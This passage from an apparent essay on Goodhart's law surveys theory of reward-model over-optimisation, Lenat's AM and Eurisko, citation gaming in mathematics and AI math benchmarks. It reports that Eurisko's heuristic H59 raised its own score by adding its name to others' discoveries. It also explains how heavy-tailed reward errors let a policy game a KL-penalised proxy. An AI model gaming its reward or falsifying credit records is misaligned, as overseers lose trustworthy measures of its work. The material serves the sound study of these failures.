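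The rule guarantees that the true reward does not fall, but only if θ is an upper bound on the true angle. If the angle is larger than θ, the result may be as bad as with no rule. The rule also needs an estimate of how often the policy takes each action, which is hard to get in large systems. Karwowski and colleagues suggest that developers could estimate θ from expert judgements. That seems feasible if the experts agree on what the goal is, but much less so if they don't.

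Caution can make the rule stop too early. If the developer knew only that the angle was at most 60°, the rule would also stop the robot at a constraint where gaining a unit of speed meant losing 0.8 units of care, although continuing would still have been worthwhile. Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in grid worlds and other small environments with randomly generated rewards. Without it, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The rule prevented every such fall, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. The 19.3% figure comes from artificial environments and does not indicate how often real training goes wrong, but it does show that a flawed proxy often does no damage even when fully optimised.

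### Leaving something out of the objective

The robot's proxy left out care altogether. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask when such an omission must lead to a bad outcome. In their model, a state of the world has several features, such as the well-being of different people. The true utility depends on all of them, while the proxy depends on only some. Each feature has a minimum value. More of any feature is better, but every feature uses up a shared, limited budget.

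Their first theorem is that if optimisation settles on a state that maximises the proxy, every feature the proxy omits is at its minimum there. Suppose some omitted feature were above its minimum. Lowering it slightly would leave the proxy unchanged and free some of the budget, which could go to a feature the proxy counts. The proxy would rise, so it can't have been at its maximum.

The theorem alone does not establish any harm, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition called compactness. It means roughly that nobody can keep moving in one direction forever while staying within the budget and above a given level of utility. Under this condition, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true utility below any chosen level, provided that some omitted feature can fall low enough.

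In *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophical reply, Neth objects to this last step because the features may not be able to fall that low. Neth's example has two features, happiness x and beauty y, neither of which can go below zero, and a budget that requires 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. True utility is x + y and the proxy is x. Maximising the proxy gives x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, for a true utility of 4.25. That is a loss for a world that starts at (3, 3) with a utility of 6, but a gain for one that starts at (2, 2) with a utility of 4. Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. Neth also points out that the condition excludes every utility function with a lower limit, although proxies can surely fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

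Neth proposes a different condition, "actual balance", which holds when some omitted feature is above its minimum today and any achievable state in which it falls to its minimum is worse than today. Together with the first theorem, this implies that maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. The condition requires only that people can rank states, even if they leave some pairs unranked, so they need not agree on numerical values.

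This is a better account of when to worry, but its premise assumes most of the conclusion, since accepting actual balance means accepting that neglecting the feature completely would be a disaster. The theorem adds that full optimisation will neglect it completely, and that result depends on the shared budget. If the omitted feature uses none of the budget, or if the proxy can't rise without it, there is no pressure to reduce it. A mathematician rewarded only for correct proofs has no reason to give up clear thinking, because it helps to produce them, but may well give up writing for readers, which takes time. The theorem also covers only the end point of optimisation, so it leaves open whether harm appears early, late or only beyond the point where people stop optimising.

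Both works favour changing the proxy along the way. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that optimisation can reach the true optimum if the proxy always follows the features to which utility is currently most and least sensitive, while the other features stay fixed. Neth replies that a developer who could measure all this would have little need for a proxy. Neth's more modest suggestion is to optimise until things get worse, then stop and look for a better proxy. This requires someone to notice the decline and identify its cause, which is difficult if the effects appear late.

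### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

These models treat the gap between proxy and goal as fixed and roughly known. Other researchers treat it as random error and study how often very large errors occur. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. A power law, for which the chance of exceeding x might shrink like 1/x³, has a heavy tail, while the bell curve has a light one.

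In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) select on a measure that is the goal plus an error, M = G + ξ, as in the example of the thousand candidates, but they vary the distributions of G and ξ. The error is independent of the goal in every row of this table except the last.

| Goal | Error | What happens under ever harder selection |
|---|---|---|
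| Bell curve | Bell curve | The goal keeps rising, though M slowly becomes less informative among the top scorers |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential | The goal rises and then levels off |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law | The goal rises, then falls back to its average in the whole pool |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail than the goal's | M becomes an almost perfect guide among the top scorers |
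| Power law | Power law with a much thicker tail than the goal's | M and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scorers |
| Unlimited on the bad side | Tail thickest where the goal is worst | The goal falls without limit |

The correlation is negative because worse candidates, though less likely to clear the bar, tend to clear it by more when they do. Suppose that errors follow the 1/x³ law, so that an error known to exceed x averages 1.5x, and that the bar is M ≥ 11. Candidates with G = 1 need an error of at least 10, so those that clear the bar have an average score of 1 + 15 = 16. Candidates with G = 0 need an error of at least 11, so those that clear it average 16.5.

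Even so, independent error can't make selection worse than choosing at random, because a candidate with a higher G is always at least as likely to pass any given threshold. Selection can do worse than random only if the error depends on G, as it does in the last row. In that example, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of G, so checking the proxy's average accuracy at each level would not reveal the problem.

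El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that such errors arise when an algorithm changes the people it serves. In a toy simulation, they compared 100,000 recommendation algorithms using a measure that underestimated how strongly past recommendations shape a user's tastes. The measure's correlation with the true goal was 0.8, but the algorithm that scored best on the measure achieved only 986 on the goal, while the best algorithm achieved 56,539. The simulation shows that a measure can correlate strongly with the goal overall even when the algorithm that scores best on it is far from the best for the goal. They don't offer this as evidence about real platforms.

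Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point, does not always help. If the reward has a heavy tail under the starting model, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model. If the true utility has a light tail, these policies are hardly more useful than the starting model.

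A model can raise its average score while staying close to the starting model by occasionally giving a vastly overrated answer and otherwise behaving as before. Suppose the starting model gives an answer that scores above t with probability 1/t³. An answer that scores above 1,000 then appears once in a billion tries. Raising its frequency to 1% adds at least 10 to the average score and produces a KL divergence of about 0.15. For scores above 100,000, a frequency of 0.01% adds the same amount with a KL divergence of only about 0.002, so more extreme errors can be exploited with less divergence. If scores followed a standard bell curve instead, raising the frequency of answers that score above 1,000 to 1% would produce a KL divergence of about 5,000.

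Kwa and colleagues show that such policies exist, and don't claim that training would find them. A developer can also rule them out by capping the reward. But a cap introduces an error of its own when extreme outcomes matter. In share trading, for example, a program with capped rewards would be penalised no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

They prove a more encouraging result for light-tailed error. If the error is also independent of the true utility, and utility has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises expected utility without limit. The independence assumption is essential. Suppose utility follows a standard bell curve and the proxy is exactly right for every outcome more than one standard deviation from the average, while for ordinary outcomes it has bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of 2. The error has a light tail and averages zero at every level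 of utility, but a very high score is far more likely to come from an ordinary outcome with a lucky error than from an excellent one, so hard selection brings expected utility back to the average.

### What kind of error reward models have

Over-optimisation is therefore not inevitable. A developer can safely optimise an imperfect proxy as hard as they like if its errors have light tails and are unrelated to the goal, and this may also be true under other conditions. To tell which case applies, the developer needs to know how the proxy errs on answers with extreme scores, but hardly any comparisons involve such answers.

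Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two publicly available reward models, of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Most of their tests on the scores of tens of thousands of random or machine-written texts pointed to light tails, though one was ambiguous. They also searched for texts that the larger model would overrate. Producing the best of these texts 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of about 13 but raised the average score by less than 0.03.

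If the errors had also been independent of the goal, the fall that Gao and colleagues measured should not have happened. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors were not independent, meaning that the features which earn an answer an undeserved score also tend to make it worse. Padding would be an example. But they can't rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavy tails, or that a better search would have found heavy tails in the public models. There are more than 10^2000 possible texts of the length they searched, and a strong optimiser might find an answer that appears once in a billion tries, which a sample of 30,000 would almost certainly miss.

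## AM and Eurisko: programs that scored their own discoveries for interest

A reward model scores answers to questions that somebody else has asked, but much of mathematics consists of choosing the questions. In the mid-1970s Douglas Lenat, a doctoral student at Stanford University, wrote a program called AM to do that. It had no theorem to prove and no opponent to beat. In his thesis, *AM* (Lenat, 1976), he wrote that it could "never succeed or fail in any absolute sense", and that its sole aim was "to maximize the interestingness level of the activities it performs". AM computed this level itself, as a proxy for good mathematics.

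### How AM chose what to do

AM started with 115 concepts from elementary set theory, such as set, union and equality, and had no concept of number or proof. The program stored each concept as a form with about 25 slots, such as definition, examples, generalisations and worth, and most of the slots were blank. About 250 rules of thumb, which Lenat called *heuristics*, filled in the blanks and created new concepts. One heuristic was to try a more general version of a concept if a search turned up very few examples of it. Another was to look at the inverse of an interesting function.

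The heuristics proposed far more work than the program could do, so AM kept the proposals on an agenda. A typical task was "fill in examples of primes". Each task came with one or more reasons, which the heuristics rated from 0 to 1,000. Apart from a scaling factor, AM then calculated the task's priority as

√(R₁² + R₂² + …) × (0.2·W_action + 0.3·W_slot + 0.5·W_concept),

where the Rs are the ratings of the reasons and the Ws are the worths of the action, the slot and the concept involved. Three reasons rated 100, 100 and 200 combine to about 245, so weak reasons add a little to a strong one. AM carried out the task with the highest priority, added any new tasks that came out of it to the agenda, and repeated the process. A higher priority also gave a task more computer time and memory.

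AM computed this score entirely from its own rules, in which one person had written down his opinions about what research is promising. A reward model at least learns from many people's comparisons.

### From sets to Goldbach's conjecture

AM looked for pairs of equal sets, found few, and created a looser version of equality that held whenever two sets had the same number of members. This led to the natural numbers and soon to arithmetic. AM reached multiplication by four different routes, one of them repeated addition, and raised the worth it assigned to multiplication as a result. It then explored the inverse of multiplication, which splits a number into factors, and the list of a number's divisors.

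One heuristic favoured extreme cases, so AM looked for numbers with very few divisors. It found none with zero divisors and only the number 1 with one. Twenty-four had exactly two, which makes them primes, and 11 had three, such as 49. All 11 were perfect squares, and their square roots always seemed to have two divisors. AM put the chance of a coincidence below one in a thousand. It raised the interest score of numbers with two divisors from 100 to 600 and of numbers with three from 200 to 700, leaving the squares of primes ranked above the primes for the moment.

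A few tasks later, AM conjectured that every number above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way, which is the fundamental theorem of arithmetic. It then treated addition as it had treated multiplication, and looked at sums of two primes. By task 106 nothing on the agenda had an interest score above 200, but AM still went on to conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes.

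AM labelled Goldbach's conjecture, a famous problem from the eighteenth century, "cute but useless". AM had found primes by studying divisors, so one of its heuristics favoured conjectures that linked primes to multiplication or division. Lenat thought the label was correct. Number theorists might disagree, because they developed sieve methods while trying to prove the conjecture.

AM next took up numbers that are the sum of two primes in only one way, and found no pattern in them. When Lenat repeated the session with a user who told the program to continue, it found that the odd ones are always a prime plus 2. A small push in either direction could decide whether AM spent a long time on a concept or dropped it. It also defined powers, found no obvious properties and moved on. Its number theory went no further, and it never mastered remainders, greatest common divisors or the relation "greater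 than".

AM's performance got worse as it moved away from its starting concepts. Lenat attributed this to the program having to judge new concepts in advance, although a concept's value often shows only in hindsight. AM also had difficulty producing heuristics suited to the concepts it had created.

### What AM's success depended on

Lenat (1977), in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics*, claimed that AM rediscovered hundreds of common concepts in an hour. Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in a paper also titled *AM*, criticized AI researchers for building impressive programs without clearly stating the theory behind them, and used AM as their example. They called its techniques "somewhat obscure" despite its performance.

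Lenat's thesis gives some support to this complaint. It reports that AM's collection grew from 115 concepts to about 300 before time and memory ran out, so AM found hundreds of common concepts only if one counts those it discarded. For the main example, Lenat reworded the printed output and cut tasks that led elsewhere, including some that he found interesting. The phrase "numbers with two divisors" is his translation of more awkward wording, and a user told the program to call them primes. Lenat disclosed all this and printed an unedited excerpt in an appendix, but the example's steady progress from divisors to Goldbach's conjecture is partly the result of his selection as well as AM's.

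The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a success in its behaviour but a "methodological failure", because nobody had done follow-up studies to find out why it succeeded and failed. Lenat had done a few experiments. In one, AM alternated between the top task on the agenda and a random one, and took twice as long. It would have taken about that long if the random tasks contributed nothing, so the ranking apparently helped. The exact ranking formula hardly mattered, however, and Lenat concluded that it was more important to keep poor tasks off the agenda than to rank the rest precisely.

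In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown attribute AM's power to its large body of heuristics, and say it eventually reached a limit because it couldn't find powerful new ones for the fields it uncovered. In *EURISKO*, a 1983 paper on AM's successor, Lenat attributes some of that power to the programming language Lisp rather than the heuristics. AM's concepts were short Lisp programs, and it made new concepts by altering their code. Lisp is so close to mathematics that small alterations often produced a meaningful concept.

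A program can test whether two lists are equal by comparing their first elements and then doing the same with the rest. Deleting the comparison of elements leaves code that tests whether the lists have the same length, which is close to the idea of number. Lenat conceded that AM's discovery of arithmetic had little significance, because he had supplied a type of collection that suits arithmetic especially well.

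If this explanation is right, good concepts were common enough among those AM could easily write that a rough interest score was enough to pick some of them out. The same score would have found fewer good concepts if they had been rarer.

### The heuristic that took credit

Lenat designed his next program, Eurisko, to overcome AM's limit by improving its own heuristics. It stored heuristics in the same form as concepts, so one heuristic could alter, copy or delete another. Each heuristic had a number called Worth, from 0 to 1,000, which reflected how useful it had been. Other things being equal, Eurisko selected heuristics with higher Worth to run.

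One of the first heuristics Eurisko produced, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat could not see why at first. He monitored it and found that whenever a new conjecture received a high score, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

The goal was to find heuristics that lead to good discoveries. Eurisko used Worth as a proxy for this, and evidently calculated it from records of which heuristic had discovered what. The conjectures may well have deserved their scores. H59 exploited the step that gave heuristics credit for good conjectures, so a better measure of mathematical interest would not have stopped it.

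AM was much less exposed to this problem because it mostly searched for mathematical concepts, such as prime numbers, which can't change their own scores. Eurisko's heuristics were pieces of code with full access to the rest of the program, including the records and the scoring. A heuristic could raise its Worth by finding something or by changing the records, and a procedure that used only Worth could not distinguish the two. H59 could do this without having any aim of its own. AlphaZero's training was safer in this respect because the network couldn't alter the rules that decided who had won.

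Lenat found this kind of cheating particularly hard to prevent, because any safeguard would also be code that the heuristics could change. He finally moved a small part of the program out of their reach. That protects the records, but it doesn't make Worth a better guide to good mathematics. Eurisko also once produced a heuristic for deleting all machine-made heuristics on the grounds that they were terrible, and this heuristic was one of the first to be deleted as a result.

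In mathematics, Eurisko considered about a thousand new concepts in 500 hours and rated 200 of them interesting, and people who later inspected them agreed. But it found none of the powerful new heuristics specific to set theory or number theory that Lenat had wanted.

Eurisko did much better at a war game called Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, in which players design fleets of spaceships on a fixed budget. It could simulate battles between designs to compare them, and its fleets won the American national tournament in 1981 and 1982. Some of its designs exploited odd details of the rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko put 101 people on ships that needed 99, and the first hit still left enough crew. Lenat admitted that such tricks had little to do with real naval design, but his goal was to win the tournament, and Eurisko couldn't rewrite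 the rules that determined the winner.

Even here, Lenat did some of the selecting himself. He reviewed the results about every 12 hours of computing time, removed heuristics he thought were invalid, and rewarded those he "understood and liked". He credited the first win about 60% to himself and 40% to Eurisko.

### Learning a score instead of writing one

Haase observes in *Discovery Systems* that after AM "no generation of automated super-mathematicians appeared". Researchers have since returned to the problem, but testing is still difficult. First Proof, which gives AI systems problems from research mathematics, says that it cannot test conjecture-making.

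*Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write the interest score. The system builds new definitions and conjectures from a few starting concepts and sends the conjectures to an automatic prover. Each candidate score is a short program that takes a concept and the theory so far and returns a number. The language model repeatedly rewrites the most successful candidates. In number theory, success is measured by how many of 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from an introductory textbook the system rediscovers within 60 seconds.

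They compared these learned scores with formulas from HR, a theory-formation program from 2000. The best of the formulas was 1 divided by the number of steps needed to construct a concept, so a concept built in four steps scores ¼. In runs that started from basic arithmetic, this formula led to about 8.6 textbook items per run, compared with 4.4 for random choices. The best learned scores led to an average of 22 to 24 items, depending on the version of the method.

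That is a large improvement on the chosen measure, but the measure doesn't reward a good concept that isn't in the textbook. The comparison also includes no ratings by mathematicians. Tsoukalas and colleagues report that even their best scores could overrate equality, the concept that had led AM to numbers, and that this filled the theory with redundant or vacuous statements.

Other researchers have trained models on citation counts. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) instead compared possible scores with choices mathematicians had already made in Mathlib. Mathlib is a large library of theorems for Lean, a proof assistant, which is software that checks every step of a proof. The chosen theorems were those that contributors marked as main results, those on curated lists such as "100 theorems", and those with names. The table gives the probability that a score ranks one of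 these theorems above another theorem from the same field. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Score | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of proof relative to statement | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| All features available once the theorem is proved | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Language model shown only the statement | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Features and language model together | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

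No single feature predicted the choices as well as the combination did. One set of weights kept 91% to 99% of the predictive signal for each of the three groups of choices, so mathematicians' tastes may differ less than we would expect from their arguments. But the people who made these choices work on the same library, and their agreement may partly reflect its conventions. People also mark theorems as important for teaching, which isn't quite the same as finding them interesting.

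The theorems in this test came from people who were not trying to raise the score. A program designed to raise it could pad its proofs, since the score favours proofs that are long relative to their statements. Gangloff made the task harder by having a language model write dull variants of 1,467 theorems that people had singled out. The features identified the original in 62% of cases when the surrounding text was included, but people had written that text to lead up to the original. Without it, accuracy was 33%, against 21% for a random choice, and even this small advantage did not carry over to new types of variant.

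Definitions, which made up much of AM's output, were harder to judge than theorems. The features available at the start ranked the main definitions above others with a probability of only 0.61, and the language model did so with a probability of 0.55. A definition's later use was a better guide, at 0.68, but its form did not predict that use. This fits Lenat's complaint about hindsight. Gangloff suggests that an exploring program could keep a new definition provisionally and judge it by what it proves useful for.

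## Citations as the measure of a leading mathematician

Anyone who wants to build a better mathematician than the leading ones needs a way to tell who is leading, and the usual way is to count citations. An author who cites a paper has used it, or at least knows about it. A citation count is therefore a rough measure of a paper's later usefulness, which Lenat found hard to judge in advance.

Citation databases began as tools for searching the literature. In *Fraudulent Publishing in the Mathematical Sciences*, Agricola, Heller and colleagues (2025) trace modern citation analysis to the work of Eugene Garfield in the 1950s and 1960s. A computer can add up the citations of any author, journal or university, and such totals appeal to governments and funding agencies, which have to compare people whose papers they can't read. In 2009 the International Mathematical Union (IMU), which awards the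 Fields Medal, and two other societies commissioned a report on this use of citations. In their brief, they complained that decision-makers who can't measure quality "replace quality by numbers that they can measure".

### Why mathematics is easy to distort

Mathematicians typically publish fewer papers than other scientists, with fewer co-authors and fewer citations, and low counts are noisy. Suppose citations arrive independently at random, and equally good papers receive 4 on average. The standard deviation is then 2, so these papers will often receive 2 or 6. If the average were 100, the standard deviation would be 10, and most of the papers would be within about 10% of the average. This is regressional Goodhart, and it would occur even if everybody were honest. Citation habits also differ between branches of mathematics, so a gap between a statistician's citation count and an algebraist's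 may reflect only those habits.

Low citation counts also make manipulation easier. The data company Clarivate's annual list of Highly Cited Researchers starts from the papers in the top 1% by citations for their field and year. Suppose a mathematics paper needs 50 citations after three years to reach the top 1%, and a paper in a larger field needs 500. If ten colleagues each publish four papers a year and cite one chosen paper in all of them, they supply 120 citations in three years. That is more than twice what the mathematics paper needs, but less than a quarter of what the other paper needs. If they cite ten chosen mathematics papers in each of their own, they can lift all ten into the top 1%.

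### Who was on the 2019 list

Clarivate's 2019 list named 89 researchers in mathematics. Agricola and colleagues counted their main affiliations, and China Medical University in Taiwan came first with 11, although it has no mathematics programme. King Abdulaziz University in Saudi Arabia had five, and Stanford and the University of California, Los Angeles had three each.

In 2021, Edward Dunne, then executive editor of the database *Mathematical Reviews*, compared the 89 with the winners of 29 prizes from major mathematical societies. Only five people were in both groups.

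| | Highly Cited Researchers, 2019 | Prizewinners |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 89 | 636 |
| Share of mathematical subjects represented | 26% | 61% |
| Common subjects | Differential equations, statistics, numerical analysis | Algebraic geometry, number theory |
| Median share of references to their own papers | 15.6% | 7.9% (winners since 2000) |

Comparing the subjects covered is a little unfair, because a group seven times as large would cover more anyway. Prizes are also a proxy. A statistician whose method thousands of people use may never win one, so the lack of overlap doesn't by itself show which list is wrong. It is harder to find an innocent explanation for the affiliations and the self-references. Dunne also looked at the 1,000 most cited authors in the *Mathematical Reviews* database, which mathematicians curate, and their median share of self-references was only 7.0%.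 Mathematicians can therefore be highly cited without citing themselves heavily, and much of the trouble may come from the journals that Clarivate counts.

One of the published figures looks like an error. Agricola and colleagues report that 0.22% of the citations to a typical prizewinner come from the prizewinner's own papers. Combined with the 7.9% in the table, this would mean that prizewinners receive about 36 citations for every reference they make. By the same calculation, the 1,000 most cited authors receive about one citation per reference.

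### How citation groups work

In the simplest kind of *citation cartel*, members agree to cite one another's papers and favoured journals whether or not they are relevant. Some groups take over a journal by getting members onto its editorial board. Reviewers and editors can also demand citations as a condition of acceptance. People outside any group can buy citations from brokers, who anonymously email researchers a list of papers and offer a fee for each citation, typically in cryptocurrency.

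The mathematician Domingo Docampo, of the University of Vigo, analysed where the most cited mathematics papers came from, and the journalist Michele Catanzaro described his findings in *Science* in January 2024. According to the extract in The Hammock Papers' *Highly-Cited* (2024), groups in China, Saudi Arabia and elsewhere were raising their colleagues' citation counts with low-quality papers. Some of their universities appeared to have no mathematics department, yet produced more highly cited mathematics papers each year than Stanford or Princeton.

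Universities gain from having Highly Cited Researchers because the Shanghai ranking, an influential league table, counts them. China Medical University was in the top 300 in 2022 but only in the top 500 by 2024, after Clarivate stopped listing mathematicians. Agricola and colleagues assume the two events are connected. A university doesn't need to produce the papers, since a listed researcher can name it as their main affiliation. Agricola and colleagues cite reports in the newspaper *El País* that some Saudi universities paid Spanish scientists to do so falsely.

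Cartels are difficult to identify from citations alone. Iztok Fister Jr, who helped develop an algorithm to detect them, told the website Retraction Watch (2017) that there is often "a very thin line" between a cartel and researchers who cite each other because they work on the same subject. In a small speciality, ten people may have written most of the relevant papers and have good reason to cite one another.

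Language models also make the papers easier to write. Agricola and colleagues expect fraudsters to use them to produce plausible text, and expect detection tools and text generators to improve in response to each other. Some fake papers are still easy to spot because automatic paraphrasing has turned "partial differential equation" into "halfway differential condition". If citations decided who counted as a leading mathematician, an AI system could try to qualify by writing thousands of papers that cite each other, without proving anything people wanted to know.

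### Clarivate drops mathematics and brings it back

In November 2023 Clarivate left mathematics off its list of highly cited researchers. *Highly Cited Researchers 2023* (2023) explains that the field is "highly fractionated", with few people working on each topic, and has low rates of publication and citation, so small increases in these rates distort the results. Clarivate concluded that mathematics was more vulnerable than other fields to people who manipulate citations for status and rewards. David Pendlebury, its head of research analysis, later gave Retraction Watch a more specific reason, that one topic had come to dominate the mathematics list, with "all the markings of people gaming".

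Manipulation also occurred in other fields. Clarivate removed about 500 candidates across all fields in 2022, more than 1,000 in 2023 and about 2,400 in 2025. One of its warning signs is that more than half of a researcher's citations come from co-authors.

Retraction Watch reports in *Math is back as Clarivate boosts integrity markers in Highly Cited Researchers* (2025) that mathematics returned to Clarivate's list in 2025 with 65 names. Clarivate's analysts now screen the most cited mathematics papers before counting citations, and discard those that would distort the result. They also discard papers by people they previously excluded over integrity concerns. Clarivate asked Docampo to run his own algorithm, which accounts for the quality of the citing work, on the names proposed for 2025, and reported that the two methods agreed. This is reassuring about the people on the list, but because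 Docampo checked only the proposed names, his results can't show who is missing.

The latest list contains 60 awards in mathematics out of 7,090 overall, according to Clarivate's *2026 Analysis* (2026). King Abdullah University of Science and Technology is the only Saudi institution with a mathematics award. Arab News' *KAUST leads Saudi universities with 16 researchers on Clarivate's 2026 Highly Cited* (2026) names six Saudi institutions across all fields, and King Abdulaziz University is not among them. This is a large change from 2019 and suggests that the screening is effective against the patterns Clarivate knows about.

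But the list is no longer a simple count of citations. Analysts decide which papers to discard and which patterns look suspicious, so they use the kind of judgement that citation counts were supposed to replace. Clarivate also keeps its exact thresholds secret because, according to its *Highly Cited Researchers* (2026), publishing them might encourage gaming. Secrecy makes the rules harder to exploit, but it also prevents mathematicians left off the list from checking whether Clarivate applied them correctly.

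Even perfect screening would not make citations a measure of quality. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's article pointed to a 2014 paper on a new definition of fractional derivatives, arguing that the paper largely paraphrases ordinary calculus. It had 2,831 citations by January 2026. If the reader is right, a weak paper could collect thousands of citations without any cartel, because many authors found it convenient to build on.

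### What the mathematical unions recommend

Clarivate's decision led the IMU and the International Council of Industrial and Applied Mathematics (ICIAM) to set up a joint working group, whose findings Agricola and colleagues published in 2025. They conclude that, with few exceptions, being on Clarivate's list is useless for identifying good mathematics, and that university rankings do more harm than good. They add that citation manipulation is a worldwide problem in all fields, and that faked results are probably rarer in mathematics than in sciences where readers have to take experiments on trust.

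The group's advice appears in *How to Fight Fraudulent Publishing in the Mathematical Sciences* (2025), which the governing bodies of both organisations endorsed. Its premise is that a complete ranking of research quality "cannot exist". The group therefore recommends that governments allocate money on the advice of experts, avoid commercial journal rankings and discourage the use of university rankings. It wants universities to judge staff by their best papers and stop requiring a fixed number of publications for a doctorate. It advises mathematicians to read the work they evaluate, cite what is relevant, and check whether a journal appears in zbMATH Open or MathSciNet, two databases that specialists curate.

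It seems right that these proposals address the incentive as well as the cheating, because a better filter alone leaves the reward for high counts in place, and people will keep looking for ways through it. *Excessive use, ill use and misuse of Bibliometrics* (2026) reviews a book whose contributors similarly argue that heavy reliance on metrics gives even otherwise honest researchers a reason to game them. However, the working group presents no evidence that universities which follow its advice make better appointments. Schubotz and Solovej (2025), in *Fraudulent Publishing in Mathematics*, call on European mathematicians to report serious irregularities and recommend zbMATH Open as a signal of quality. A place in that database could become a target too, though a journal would have to get past specialist editors.

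The case for metrics is stronger than the working group's advice suggests. A committee with 300 applicants for one post cannot read everybody's best papers carefully, but it can look up 300 citation counts in a day. A count also gives someone from an unfamiliar university something to set against a rival's letters from famous friends. Experts may favour their own subject without noticing. The prizewinners' most common subjects were algebraic geometry and number theory, but we can't tell from the list of winners how much this reflects the depth of those subjects and how much it reflects the tastes of prize committees.

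Outsiders can also check citation data. Dunne could show that something was wrong with the 2019 list because anyone with a database can count self-references, whereas a committee that favours its friends may leave no record of it.

But citations still reflect the biases of the people who make them. Clarivate admits that its list is "very male-heavy" and attributes this to biases in scholarly communication generally. A citation count is probably most useful as a reason to take a second look, for instance when a committee is about to reject someone whose work many strangers have used. It is much less useful as a ranking that decides money or jobs, because those uses give people a reason to manipulate it.

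### Training models to propose ideas that win citations

AI researchers have begun to use citations as a reward. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes reinforcement learning from community feedback, a method that closely follows the procedure for training on human preferences. The researchers take two papers from the same field and year, and label the one with significantly more citations as better. They train a model, Scientific Judge, to predict the label from the titles and abstracts. They then use Scientific Judge as a reward model to train another model, Scientific Thinker, to propose ideas with high predicted impact.

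A second project, *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (2026), extracted a research goal and an idea from each of more than 100,000 computer science papers and graded each idea by its paper's citations, adjusted for year of publication. The project trained a reward model to predict the grade from the goal and the idea. It then trained a language model, first on examples and then by reinforcement learning with the predicted grade as the reward.

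The researchers compared each generated idea with a historical one that had the same goal, and weighted the judgement by how well cited the historical idea had been, because measuring success with the same reward model would have been circular. The model trained by reinforcement learning consistently achieved a higher estimated impact than the original model and the one trained only on examples. The researchers call citations a noisy proxy. Their test removes part of the circularity, but it still uses citations to weight the historical ideas, and a generated idea has no citations until somebody carries it out and publishes the result.

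All four Goodhart mechanisms could affect such systems. Citations depend partly on luck, so the ideas the model rates highest will tend to be overrated. This regressional error is probably the mildest of the four problems, because training on many papers averages out much of the noise.

The extremal problem is more serious. The training papers all describe work that somebody completed and published, while a generated idea may be impossible to carry out. A judge that sees only titles and abstracts cannot check this, so in mathematics an abstract announcing a proof of a famous conjecture would presumably score well whether or not a proof existed.

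Causal Goodhart can arise because papers on busy topics have more potential citers. A model might learn to favour those topics in its proposals, which would raise the predicted count without making the ideas any better. Matching papers by field and year removes some of this effect, but "mathematics" is a broad field. A judge trained on pairs like those behind the 2019 list could learn to score differential equations above algebraic geometry. If many researchers then chose topics by its scores, they would work on the same ones and cite one another, and the new citations would seem to confirm the judge's predictions.

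Citation cartels add an adversarial problem, because their papers enter the training data as examples of good taste. Clarivate's analysts can remove a suspicious name from a list of 60, but nobody can inspect 100,000 papers in the same way. If funding agencies ever used such a judge to rank proposals, applicants would have a reason to tailor their proposals to it.

One alternative is to train models on results that a group of friends can't produce by citing each other. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) uses published benchmark scores to determine which of two ideas worked better. Small models trained this way matched or beat leading general models at predicting the better idea. The researchers warn that the leaderboards they used may contain errors, that they covered only language processing, and that they have not yet shown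 how much the predictions help people choose ideas. Most research mathematics has no leaderboard, so mathematicians could use this approach only where they have a common set of problems on which to compare methods.

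## Testing AI against mathematicians: Olympiads, FrontierMath and First Proof

Mathematicians can be judged by a test instead of by their citations. Everyone gets the same problems, and nobody can raise their score by trading citations. But the test's designers still have to decide what counts as an answer, who marks it and which humans to compare the AI systems with. The best-known tests of AI in mathematics differ on all three, so success in one can be a poor guide to success in another.

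### A contest for school pupils

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest for school pupils. It has six problems worth seven points each, and contestants must write full proofs. In July 2025, according to OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*, one of the company's general-purpose reasoning models scored 35 points out of 42, a gold-medal level score equivalent to five complete solutions. Google DeepMind announced the same score for one of its own models.

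The IMO's graders marked DeepMind's proofs, while OpenAI asked former medallists to mark its own. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, warned that the organisers could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing power they had used and whether a person had helped. Pupils get four and a half hours for three problems, with no computer. A system that makes thousands of attempts in parallel may finish on time but under very different conditions.

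The human competitors were also some of the world's best teenagers, not research mathematicians. The organisers choose problems that a well-prepared pupil can solve in an afternoon without university mathematics. A researcher often doesn't know whether a problem has a solution, and may spend a year finding out.

### FrontierMath: marking only the final answer

FrontierMath is a set of much harder problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. Each problem has a definite final answer, such as a number, and a program checks the system's answer against it, which makes marking quick and consistent. The hardest problems form Tier 4.

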